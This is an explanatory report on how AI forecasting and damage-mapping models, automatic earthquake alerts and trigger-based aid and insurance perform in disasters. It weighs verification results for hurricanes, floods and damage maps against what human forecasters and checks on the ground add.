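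Google took a different approach to strong storms by training a model directly on past cyclones. Alet, Andersson and colleagues describe it in a *Nature* paper, *Operational Tropical Cyclone Forecasting with AI* (2026). According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), WeatherNext Cyclones learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the tracks and strengths of nearly 5,000 past storms. It produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and now produces 1,000, which gives forecasters a better chance of seeing rare outcomes such as a storm that strengthens within hours.

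Google tested the model on cyclones from 2023 and 2024. On average, its three-day forecasts of a storm's track, intensity and extent of strong winds were as accurate as other leading models' two-day forecasts. The intensity comparison included HWRF, a physics-based model built for hurricanes. Google equates the gain with about ten years of normal progress in forecasting. The model's average three-day error was around 100 km in position and 11 knots in wind speed. These are Google's own results, though National Hurricane Center forecasters collaborated on the work.

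Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) provide a partial outside check in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. The researchers, from the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, tested WeatherNext 2, a later version of the model. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. The finding does not extend to every AI model, since they cite another comparison in which an American physics-based ensemble beat several AI ensembles at predicting storm tracks.

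WeatherNext 2 tended to underestimate peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. This appears to contradict Google's claim about intensity, especially since *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones as almost identical in performance. The results probably differ because the tests used different outputs. Chalumeau and colleagues took the strongest wind from the model's map of the atmosphere, which smooths small, intense features. Google's models also produce separate estimates of each storm's strength, learned from the storm records. A user who mistakes the wind map for the intensity forecast could underestimate the storm.

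Training choices can also make AI models forecast storms as too weak. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* describes a test model, built like the centre's operational AI model, that tracked storms well but greatly underestimated their strength. When researchers left out rollout, a stage in which the model is trained on chains of its own forecasts, it kept most of its accuracy on tracks. Its intensity forecasts became comparable to those of the physics-based model, and better beyond 36 hours. ECMWF is also testing a second AI step that corrects forecasts of storm strength that are too low. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* gives the example of Hurricane Fausto in July 2026. The corrected forecasts closely followed the storm's strengthening, while the uncorrected ones stayed too weak, but a single storm can't show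 how often the correction helps.

WeatherNext 3 made small, consistent improvements over its predecessor in average track and intensity forecasts, but its range of possible intensities was generally too narrow, more so than the older model's. An official who needs to know the chance of an unusually strong storm may care more about that range than about the average.

### Forecasting a river without a gauge

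Flood models have a more basic shortage of data, because most rivers have no gauge. The traditional method is to adjust a river model until it reproduces the local gauge's past readings, which is impossible on a river without a gauge. An AI flood model can instead learn from thousands of other rivers that have gauges.

For each gauged river, developers give the model the weather over the preceding months and a fixed description of the land that drains into the river, including its area, slope, soil and climate. As the model trains on the flows of many rivers, it learns how a river's response to rain depends on the land. The same storm may produce a sharp peak in flow on steep clay and a slow rise on flat, sandy ground. To forecast a river without a gauge, the model needs only the weather and the description of the land, which satellites and global maps provide.

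Researchers can test how well a model forecasts floods on rivers without gauges by hiding some gauges during training and then comparing its forecasts with the hidden readings. Google researchers did so with data from 5,680 gauges in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). They compared their model with the Global Flood Awareness System, a physics-based service run by the European Union's Copernicus programme. The AI model's forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were about as reliable as the older system's same-day estimates, or more reliable. The AI model was also at least as accurate for floods of a size expected once in five years as the older system was for those expected once a year.

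This could give a village downstream of an ungauged valley its first usable forecast, which is a strong argument for AI in places with few instruments. But the hidden-gauge test can only be run where gauges exist. They are more common in wealthy countries and on larger rivers, so the test provides weaker evidence about small rivers in regions without gauges. A description of the land may also leave out a dam whose operators release water before a storm, or fallen trees under a bridge, both of which residents may know about.

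Good results for rivers also do not show that a model can forecast flash floods. The 2024 model forecast daily flows, but a creek can rise and fall within an afternoon. Few such creeks have gauges, so a researcher testing a flash-flood model may have to rely on news and emergency reports. If the model predicts a flood and no report exists, either the forecast was a false alarm or nobody reported the flood. Unreported floods are more likely in remote areas, where such a test would make the model look worse than it is. Floods that the model missed and nobody reported would make it look better than it is.

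### From an accurate forecast to a useful warning

Some of these tests can't measure false alarms. Chalumeau and colleagues chose 178 cyclones already known to have reached hurricane strength, so their results could not include predictions of hurricanes that never formed. They caution against treating the results as guidance on using any of the models for warnings. The ensemble tests on heat included days when no heat record was set, so they can measure false alarms. A city could use the archives from those tests to calculate how many misses and false alarms it would have had at its own warning threshold.

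The AI models in these tests forecast averages over large areas. The grid cells were up to 28 km wide in Zhang and colleagues' test and up to about 170 km wide in Van Velthoven and colleagues' test. A forecast can be correct for a cell of either size but several degrees wrong for a valley or a crowded district within it. Local measurements can show whether such errors recur, and forecasters can then correct for them.

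An extra day of accuracy also does not necessarily give people an extra day of warning, although Google presents its result as both. Officials could order an evacuation a day earlier with the same uncertainty as before. They could also order it at the usual time and use the better forecast to move fewer people, which might save money and prevent deaths during the evacuation but would not give anyone more time to leave. Tests on past storms can't show which they would choose. Live hurricane seasons show how forecasters use a model under pressure, and field trials of flood alerts show whether people receive a warning and act on it.

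Estimating how many lives a better forecast saved would require comparing what people did with and without it. Accurate forecasts of wind and rain did not prevent the deaths in Typhoon Haiyan.

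## Hurricane forecasts and damage maps in use

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center have used AI models since late June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). They compare the output of many models and publish an official forecast every six hours, so an AI model's error reaches the public only if a forecaster lets it through. Analysts who map storm damage with AI also check the results before sharing them.

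### The 2025 season

After each season the Center compares its forecasts with the "best track", its final reconstruction of each storm's path and strength. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025. It scores only the guidance that forecasters had in time. For example, the official forecast based on noon conditions goes out at three o'clock, but the main US physics-based model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), doesn't finish its noon run until about four. Forecasters therefore use an earlier run, shifted to match the storm's current position and strength, and the Center scores that version.

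The average errors in the position of a storm's centre in the Atlantic, in kilometres, were:

| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Google DeepMind | 49 | 77 | 123 | 321 |
| Official forecast | 58 | 91 | 151 | 312 |
| Consensus of models (HCCA) | 58 | 97 | 162 | 301 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 70 | 121 | 190 | 323 |
| HAFS-A, physics-based | 84 | 133 | 198 | 334 |
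| GFS, physics-based | 85 | 146 | 238 | 671 |

The average errors in a storm's strongest wind, in knots, were:

| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Google DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| Official forecast | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Consensus of models (HCCA) | 9.2 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| HAFS-A, physics-based | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
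| GFS, physics-based | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 32.2 |

HCCA is a formula that combines forecasts from several models according to their past performance and is meant to correct their biases. HAFS-A is a regional model built for hurricanes.

DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors at every lead time up to four days. Its errors at two and three days were 16 to 18% smaller than those of the official forecast. The consensus did best at five days, but the comparison includes only 59 forecasts at that lead time. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm also tend to share their errors, so the small differences at five days mean little.

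Part of DeepMind's lead over the physics-based models may come from averaging, because its entry is the mean of an ensemble, while the ECMWF and GFS entries are single forecasts. The three-day error was 238 km for the single GFS forecast, 186 km for the GFS ensemble mean and 123 km for DeepMind, so averaging would account for less than half of DeepMind's lead over the single GFS forecast.

In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's track forecasts were furthest ahead at long range, with a five-day error of 162 km against 207 km for the official forecast. The official forecast was more accurate than DeepMind's on intensity at every lead time. HAFS-A was well behind on track but had the smallest intensity errors of all at four and five days.

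These gains are small compared with the remaining uncertainty. The Center draws its forecast cone from circles large enough to contain two-thirds of its recent track errors. For 2026, the three-day circle in the Atlantic has a radius of 176 km, while DeepMind's average advantage at three days was 28 km. A coastal county that switched to DeepMind's forecast track would still be unsure whether the storm would hit it.

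Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports provisional results for 2026 up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as good as the official ones, and HCCA's were better than either. The figures combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, so they aren't directly comparable with the tables. The Pacific had a record number of hurricanes in 2026, and DeepMind's advantage at five days may come mostly from there, as it did in 2025.

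### Hurricane Melissa, October 2025

The Center issued its first advisory on Melissa on 21 October 2025. The winds steering the storm were weak, nobody knew how quickly it would develop, and the models disagreed widely about its path. Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, describes what forecasters issued as it approached Jamaica:

| Time before landfall | Official forecast |
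|---|---|
| 5 days | Rapid strengthening from 40 knots to 125 knots (category 4) over western Jamaica |
| 4 days | A major hurricane over western Jamaica, with a position error of only 20 km |
| Nearly 3 days | Landfall in Jamaica at category 5 |

Hurricane Melissa came ashore at New Hope, Jamaica, on 28 October with winds of 160 knots, which tied the Atlantic record for a landfall. The five-day forecast of 125 knots was 35 knots too low, but it had correctly predicted a very dangerous hurricane when Melissa was still a weak tropical storm.

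DeepMind's track forecasts were the best of any individual model and were about as good as the official forecast or slightly better. The official forecast had smaller intensity errors than every model in the comparison at lead times up to four days. For Melissa, then, forecasters added little to the track accuracy DeepMind already offered, but they gave Jamaica a better estimate of how strong the storm would be.

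Reinhart, a senior specialist at the Center, presents the Melissa forecasts as a success. Forecasts for other storms in 2025 were less accurate. Forecasters underestimated how fast Erick would strengthen before it struck Mexico in June, and they wrongly expected Jerry to strengthen.

Hurricane Melissa killed 45 people in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti, according to preliminary counts, although it made landfall in Jamaica and Cuba, not Haiti. A forecast can accurately predict a storm's centre and peak wind and still not give people far from the centre the information they need.

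### Hurricane Isaias, October 2026

Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, in early October 2026. KJZZ describes it as a category 2 storm, while The Straits Times calls it a major storm, a term forecasters normally keep for category 3 and above. Conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model predicted one towards the western Panhandle from the start. The Center's own blended forecast was more accurate than DeepMind's model on intensity.

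The case favours the AI model on the decision that matters most to a local official, whether to prepare at all. An official in Destin who looked only at the conventional models would at first have expected the worst of the storm far to the west. But neither news report gives the times of the official forecasts and warnings, so it is unclear how soon forecasters moved their track to Florida, or whether DeepMind's early success gave residents any extra time.

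A week before Isaias formed, DeepMind's model also indicated that it could. This success means little without a count of the model's false alarms, as with the watcher's calls in the river town.

### What forecasters add

In 2025, DeepMind's hurricane track forecasts were, on average, more accurate than the official forecasts at most lead times. This weakens the case for letting people adjust the track without a specific reason. The comparison does not show how well forecasters would do without DeepMind's output, because they could see it while they worked.

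Human forecasters' best-measured contribution is to intensity forecasts. At 12 hours, the official forecast's average error in the Atlantic was 6.1 knots, compared with 7.1 for DeepMind, and its lead in the eastern Pacific was similar. Dan Brown, who heads the Center's operations, told AFP that specialists use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, which an algorithm does not do. His explanation fits the Atlantic results, where the forecasters' advantage was clearest at short range. From 36 to 60 hours, though, DeepMind's intensity errors there were slightly smaller.

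Forecasters also predicted more cases of rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in a day, than the models they were compared with in 2023–25. The Center used DeepMind's model in only the last of those three seasons, so this is weak evidence that forecasters predict rapid intensification better than that model does.

Consistency between forecasts is harder to value. A county that has started to move hospital patients can lose time and trust if the predicted landfall jumps back and forth. In a comparison that left out DeepMind, Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official track changed less from one forecast to the next in 2023–25 than the tracks from the GFS, the ECMWF and UK models, and two consensus formulas.

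Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in September 2026, is a single example. According to Michael Lowry's article for Local 10, DeepMind's track at first jumped about while the official track moved steadily east, but DeepMind still had a much lower average error. Franklin nevertheless thought that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A forecast can also be steady because forecasters are slow to accept new evidence, and Lowry thinks that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. Averaging DeepMind's last few runs would also produce a steadier track. Comparing the official forecast with that average would show whether forecasters add anything beyond smoothing.

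The evidence that forecasters gain accuracy by choosing among models is weaker than their own descriptions suggest. Brown says that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, and that specialists judge which ones suit a storm and blend them. But in 2023–25 the official Atlantic track forecasts were only about as accurate as the best automatic consensus. In 2025 they beat the HCCA consensus at every lead time except five days, but that year forecasters had DeepMind's output, which the Center did not add to any of its consensus formulas until 2026.

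A forecaster's judgement about models can still prevent a serious mistake. ECMWF's AI model tracked storms well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. A forecaster who knows this can use its track forecasts and disregard its wind speeds. Software can apply the same rule once somebody has found the fault.

Forecasters also decide where to collect observations. When Humberto and Imelda were close together in 2025, the Center sent a jet around both storms on the same flight for the first time, to get more data into the models. Cangialosi and colleagues believe such extra data helps explain why track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings are in force, though storms near the coast may also be easier to forecast for other reasons. AI models need good starting data too, so choosing where to collect it would remain useful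 even if forecasters stopped adjusting tracks.

Communication is the least measured of the forecasters' contributions. KJZZ quotes Michael Brennan, the Center's director, as saying that forecasters translate a hurricane forecast into the hazards people need to pay attention to. The closest measured result is that official forecasts predicted the area of strong winds around a storm better than a consensus of models did in 2023–25. The Center's scores do not measure whether residents understood the forecast or acted on it.

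### How a model labels damaged buildings

After a hurricane, emergency managers need to know which buildings it damaged. Drone teams at recent disasters have returned 47 to 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts on the scene can examine. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes an AI system that labels the buildings in such images.

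Mapping software first joins the photographs into a single picture in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. An existing database supplies the building outlines. A neural network, trained on 17,624 labelled buildings from earlier disasters, then assigns each pixel to a damage class. The program adds up the pixels inside each outline and gives the building one label: no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed, or unclassified if no building is visible.

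Manzini and colleagues tested the model on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were not in its training data. It scored 0.554 on macro F1, compared with 0.175 for random labels. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of each class's F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false labels. The model did much better than chance, but its labels are not accurate enough to rely on for a particular house.

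Satellites cover more ground in less detail. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that trains a new model for each disaster, so it doesn't rely on past disasters that may look different. An analyst marks some damaged and intact buildings on the new image, the model learns from those examples, and the system applies the model to the rest of the image. One round of labelling, training and review takes an hour or two, and a simpler method updates its results within seconds of each new label.

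After the 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii, satellite images became available at 9 a.m., and Microsoft's team delivered its damage assessment by 1 p.m. The assessment marked 1,700 buildings as damaged, with an estimated accuracy of about 97%. No survey on foot could cover a town that fast, and a map that arrives in time to direct the first crews is useful even if some of its labels are wrong.

### Drone maps after Debby and Helene

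Florida's emergency teams used the drone system after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. It labelled 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing. The researchers inspected all the labels before emergency managers received any.

That inspection stopped at least one bad map. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) explains that the field team at Dekle Beach had reduced the resolution of its images to send them over a weak connection. The researchers judged the resulting labels invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution images, 82.6% of the buildings received a different label. Shifting the building outlines to match the picture then changed 39.1% of the labels. These figures don't measure how often the labels were wrong, but they show how much a label can depend on image resolution and the position of the building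 outlines, as well as on damage.

The people who caught the problem had built the system and knew that blurred images would cause errors. A county official with only the coloured map would have had less reason to doubt it. Manzini and colleagues accept that future deployments can't depend on developers being available to check every map.

Images took about a day to reach the researchers in every case, mainly because of poor connections, so cutting the computing time further would barely have helped managers. Running the model beside the drone team would remove much of the delay, but it would also show the output to people who may not know its faults.

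An exercise in Florida and Missouri in May 2026 tested a newer version of the model on nine maps containing 320 buildings. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that the road labels were unusable. The model marked 35% of the road length as damaged when the true figure was about 5%, and on one map it marked nearly 80% as totally damaged. Shadows, dark asphalt and road lines that didn't match the images appeared to cause errors.

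The building labels scored 0.834, which here is effectively the share of labels that were correct. The researchers call this part of the system mature, but that overstates the result. Only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so a map that marked every building as undamaged could have scored up to 0.90. The researchers acknowledge that the exercise tested the procedure around the model well but was a weak test of the model itself.

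Drone teams, the data manager who runs the model and the emergency managers who use the map usually have no direct contact with one another, so a drone pilot who has just driven down a road that the map marks as destroyed has no regular way to correct the map.

### Different pictures of the same building

People can label damage to the same building differently in drone and satellite images. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared damage labels for 15,814 buildings seen in both kinds of image after Hurricanes Harvey, Michael and Ian. The drone and satellite labels differed for at least 29% of the buildings, even when the researchers used the satellite view whose label best matched the drone label. Labels from two satellite views of the same building differed only 7% of the time, so inconsistent labelling is unlikely to explain the gap between drone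 and satellite labels.

Satellite images generally showed less damage than drone images. When a drone image showed minor damage, the satellite label was more often "no damage" than "minor damage". Both types of image showed similar numbers of destroyed buildings, which are easier to recognise from far away.

The drone label may be wrong. Floodwater can ruin the inside of a house without damaging the roof, and neither kind of image would show that. A model trained on such labels can reproduce them perfectly and still be wrong about the house. An inspector who goes inside, or an owner who describes the waterline on the wall, has information that better image analysis can't recover.

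### Where checks on the ground correct the map

Most published accuracy figures for damage maps come from people checking the maps against the same images the model used. Microsoft's maps of Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa were checked this way. Around Black River, the map identified an estimated 96% of the damaged buildings, and 82% of the buildings it marked as damaged were damaged. Around Montego Bay, the figures were 86% and 71%. This kind of check can find buildings that the model misclassified, but not damage that the images don't show.

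Cloud was a bigger problem, hiding 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings in the Black River images and 17,000 of the 61,000 around Montego Bay. The map marked these buildings as unknown, and a relief agency that treated "unknown" as "undamaged" would have overlooked more than half of the Black River buildings. People on the ground could help most in these areas, where even a few reliable reports would be better than no information.

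Two checks against conditions on the ground gave very different results. After a 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, the map identified 80% of the damaged buildings, and 86% of the buildings it marked as damaged were damaged. After that year's earthquakes in Turkey, a team led by Anu Ramachandran compared Microsoft's map with the known condition of health facilities. The map correctly marked 94% of the undamaged facilities as undamaged but identified only 43% of the damaged ones. Judging the area around each facility instead of the building alone raised the share of damaged facilities identified to 71% but produced more false alarms.

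Robinson and colleagues say the program missed damaged buildings partly because it doesn't count rubble that falls outside a building's outline as damage to that building. A medical coordinator in Turkey could have trusted most of the map's damage warnings for health facilities, but had little reason to assume from the map that the other facilities were undamaged.

Crews may check the wrong places. After Hurricanes Debby and Helene, practitioners immediately inspected roads that the drone system marked as damaged and largely ignored those it marked as clear, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025). This is a sensible use of scarce crews if the map rarely misses damage. But crews correct false alarms within hours, while a blocked road marked as clear may stay unnoticed until an ambulance reaches it. Sending a few crews to places marked as clear,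 or telephoning residents there, would catch some of these misses and help managers estimate how many remain.

### Fifty per cent accuracy within a day

Emergency managers seem less worried about errors than the developers are. Thomas Manzini, who helped build the drone system, ran tabletop exercises with practitioners in Florida and found them open to working with 50% accuracy if they got the information within a day. Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* relies on Manzini's own account for this and doesn't give the number of participants.

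The 50% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the map was classifying. If it only separates damaged buildings from intact ones, random labels would be right half the time. With five equally common classes, random labels would be right 20% of the time, and 50% would be a useful improvement. The time limit is also tight, since images from the 2024 hurricanes took about a day to reach the researchers. A manager who insisted on that limit might leave no time for anyone to review the labels.

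The managers may also be tolerant partly because they have not considered accuracy closely. The researchers trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies to use the system, and only one question from the group was about how well the model had performed in tests. Participants cared more about whether the output would fit their existing procedures. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven answered "maybe" and one said no.

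Low accuracy is easier to accept when someone will check the label before doing anything irreversible. A crew sent to an undamaged street loses an hour. The harm was much greater in Lake Charles, Louisiana, after Hurricane Laura in 2020, when officials used drone images instead of ground inspections. People, not an AI model, labelled those images, and their mistakes led to the demolition of houses that the owners could have repaired. According to a National Academies study that Manzini and colleagues cite, the agencies involved then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

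## Alerts and payments that start automatically

Some emergency systems send an alert or payment as soon as a measurement or forecast passes a threshold, without anyone approving it individually. Earthquake alerts work this way because they have to go out within seconds, before an official could read a message about them. People choose the threshold, the action and the assumptions behind them in advance.

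Alerts and payments can start automatically without AI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1303* attributes a false earthquake alert in December 2025 to an alleged AI system, but the US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the alert system, describes only processing software. Flood aid in Bangladesh has started on forecasts from river models, and drought insurance in Malawi depended on a calculation of how much water maize needs. An AI forecast could be used in the same kind of rule, but a more accurate forecast would not correct a wrong assumption in the rule.

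### Seconds before an earthquake

An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves, followed by slower ones that do most of the damage. The fast waves travel through rock at about 6 km a second and the slower ones at about 3.5, so the gap between them grows with distance. ShakeAlert, the USGS warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, works in that gap:

1. Seismometers near the source detect the fast waves and send their readings to a processing centre.
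2. Software filters out noise and checks that enough stations agree. At least four must report, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*.
3. From the first few seconds of data, the software estimates the earthquake's position and magnitude, and how strongly the ground will shake in each area.
4. If the estimates pass fixed thresholds, ShakeAlert sends a message to its partners, who alert people's phones. The federal Wireless Emergency Alert system requires a magnitude of at least 5.0 and covers the area where people can expect at least light shaking.
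5. The software revises its estimates as more readings arrive.

Automatic earthquake alerts can give people only a few seconds of warning. When a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 63 km east of Carson City, Nevada, on 9 December 2024, the system sent its first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began (ShakeAlert, 2024). By then the damaging waves had travelled roughly 57 km, so anyone closer than that felt them before the message was sent. Carson City had about two seconds of warning and Reno about six. The first magnitude estimate was correct, and the estimated position was 5 km off.

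An officer who took ten seconds to check that estimate would have used up all the warning time in both cities. Skill and local knowledge could not make up for that delay, which is the strongest argument for sending such alerts without human approval. Automatic alerts can still arrive too late. *ShakeAlert System Technical Updates* (Given and de Groot, 2023) reports long delays in delivering phone alerts for an earthquake near Ojai, California, in August 2023.

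A false alert also does most people little harm, since they only have to stop and take cover for a moment, so the cost-loss rule justifies acting on a low probability. In June 2026 the system at first overestimated a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, and alerted people in Reno, more than 180 miles away. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said she would rather receive an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered (Palma, 2026, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*).

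### The false alert of December 2025

At 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. Phones as far away as San Francisco received the alert, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. Five seismometers near the California–Nevada border sent readings that the processing centre misidentified as an earthquake. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were not sufficient.

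Five stations were enough to meet the threshold of four, but they weren't five independent sources, because three shared a communications fault. If the software had counted those three as one source, it would have had only three sources and sent no alert. However, where stations are few, a stricter rule that waits for another independent station could delay a real alert until it is no longer useful.

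Residents near the supposed epicentre could have reported within a minute that nothing had moved, which would have helped USGS cancel the alert but not prevent it. A technician may know that one station sits beside a busy road, or that several depend on the same connection, but that knowledge can prevent a false alert only if someone has already put it into the software.

In January 2026 USGS was still working on the repair, which included changes to how the software recognises and handles false triggers. The agency intended to keep the system's speed and did not propose adding human approval.

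The Berkeley team behind the MyShake warning app counted more than 170 correct alerts since 2019 and called the Nevada alert the first false one, according to *USGS confirms false 5.9 quake reported in Nevada* (Phan, 2025), which attributes the figures to its own broadcaster. That is a good record, but the count doesn't show how many damaging earthquakes the system missed. An alert for a real earthquake can also go to far too many people, as the June 2026 alert did.

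### Sending aid before a flood

Aid agencies usually have days or weeks to act, but they often lose that time to damage surveys, appeals for money and arguments over who should receive it. In 2019, cash from the UN's emergency fund reached flooded households in Bangladesh 100 days after the water peaked. Anticipatory action avoids much of this delay by settling the trigger, the plan and the source of the money in advance. Because nobody knows at that point which district will flood, the parties have less reason to bargain for their own side. An official who follows the agreed plan also doesn't have to stake her reputation on an uncertain forecast.

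Payment can then be very fast. Before Tropical Cyclone Jude struck Mozambique in 2025, the UN fund released money in 13 minutes, according to ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service.

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, describe the triggers that the UN used on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in 2020. Both depended on forecasts for a single gauging station:

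| | Readiness trigger | Payment trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 10 days | 5 days |
| Threshold | More than a 50% chance of a once-in-five-years flow (100,000 cubic metres a second) for three days running | A forecast water level of 20.35 m, which is 0.85 m above the government's danger level |
| Date reached | 4 July | 11 July |
| Result | Staff checked names and payment accounts | The World Food Programme (WFP) sent cash |

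Using two triggers limits the resources an agency risks on an early, less certain forecast. If the flood risk had receded after 4 July, the agency would have wasted some telephone calls. By the time it committed the cash, it had a more reliable forecast and a list of people to pay.

WFP sent 4,500 taka (about $53, enough for roughly two weeks of food) to each of 23,434 households. More than half received it on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak at the gauge. The rule had removed the need for a new decision, but staff still had to check accounts, and the last group waited until 30 July because those checks took longer.

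### What the early cash achieved

WFP had a contract with only one mobile-payment company, bKash, so it could not pay households on its lists whose bKash accounts were inactive, blocked or incorrectly recorded. Pople and colleagues used these households as a comparison group. Ten to 12 weeks after the payments, they interviewed 6,803 households selected for payment and 2,235 others by telephone, and compared households within the same villages.

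The cash appears to have helped modestly. Among households without the transfer, 53% had prepared for the flood in some way, and the transfer raised that share by about six percentage points. It raised the share that moved livestock to safety from 17% to about 21%, and the share whose children had eaten three meals the day before from 80% to about 84%. The transfer also raised average life satisfaction from 2.0 to 2.4 on a ten-point scale. Adults' diets and borrowing did not clearly improve.

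The largest effect was on hunger during the flood. In a smaller survey that December, 29% of the comparison group recalled an adult going a whole day without eating, and households that received payments were 62% less likely to report this. People had to remember events from five months earlier, so the figure is less reliable than the others.

The researchers did not assign the money at random, and they had no data from before the flood. Households with working accounts had slightly more schooling and may have been better organised in ways nobody measured. The results held when the researchers looked only at people paid on 14 July, who had no time to reactivate an account after the verification call. Among people with no schooling, the gains in food and life satisfaction were similar, but the effects on preparation and lost property were no longer statistically clear.

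The study compares cash with no cash, so it can't show that early cash does more good than the same amount paid later. Evidence from the payment dates is mixed. Children in households paid on 30 July gained about as much as those in households paid on 14 July. The late payments seem to have led to fewer preparations, as one would expect, but the difference was too uncertain to mean much. In the abstract of a 2024 version, Pople and colleagues claimed a benefit from acting one day earlier, but the published abstract does not include that claim. The study is stronger evidence for giving cash than for giving it early, though there is good reason to think that money for moving a cow is worth more before a flood.

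The money may also have worked as a warning. Only 60% of the comparison group said they had received any warning of the flood, and families might have taken an unexpected payment as a sign that officials were worried.

In 2025 agencies activated such triggers 146 times in 54 countries, releasing almost $120 million and reaching 9.6 million people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). These totals don't separate activations that were followed by a disaster from false alarms, and they can't include disasters that didn't set off a trigger. To let donors judge whether the thresholds are too high or too low, agencies would have to publish the number of correct, false and missed activations for each trigger.

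### Malawi's drought insurance

In 2015 Malawi paid $4.7 million for drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an insurer set up under the African Union. The policy would pay up to $30 million if a model called Africa RiskView estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people and that helping them would cost more than $58.58 million. The model used satellite measurements of rainfall to calculate whether a standard crop had received enough water. It then combined any shortfall with fixed data on poverty and vulnerability to estimate the number of people affected.

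A severe drought followed, and the president declared an emergency in April 2016. In May a national committee that included UN agencies found that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model's figure was 20,594, so the policy paid nothing. In *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for the charity ActionAid, Reeves (2017) adds that the model placed those people in central Malawi, while field studies found the worst conditions in the south.

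The insurer first checked the rainfall data and found that the satellite figures agreed with rain gauges. It then worked with researchers from Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources to survey households. The model was set up for maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, but many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety, as African Risk Capacity (2016) explained when it announced a revised policy. According to Reeves, the 90-day variety made up 60% of the maize planted.

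Slow-growing maize can recover from a dry spell if rain comes later in the season. Maize that matures in 90 days has less time to recover, and in 2015–16 the dry weather came when it most needed water. Switching the model to the 90-day maize raised the estimate of people affected from 20,594 to about 2 million, which was enough for a payout of $8.1 million.

Malawi had expected any payout to arrive in May 2016, in time to start distributing food by August. The insurer announced the payment in November, and the money arrived in January 2017, eight months late. The payout covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response.

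Finding this error did not require traditional knowledge or a better satellite, because the farmers knew what they had planted and the government itself had promoted the faster-growing maize. According to Reeves, the insurer suggested that the mistake may have come from fitting the model to past droughts instead of current farming. A model fitted this way can match past droughts well and still be wrong about this year's crops.

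The insurer, African Risk Capacity, considers the model robust and says it worked once it used the right crop. Reeves argues that it also left out rising food prices and the after-effects of earlier droughts and floods. The corrected figure was still less than a third of the committee's, but the committee counted everyone who would lack food, including people whom drought alone might not have left hungry. ActionAid opposes this type of insurance in principle, but its criticism of the delay doesn't depend on that view.

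They also disagree about how the payment came about. A senior official told Reeves that the insurer had refused to review its decision and that the government had to appeal to the board. In September Malawi's finance minister told a newspaper that the two sides had agreed on $4 million, which suggests bargaining. The insurer denied any negotiation and said that it had only agreed to change the crop. It confirmed that the policy had no set procedure for reviewing a decision. The payment was meant to be settled by calculation, but the two sides argued for months because they had not agreed beforehand what to do if the calculation was wrong.

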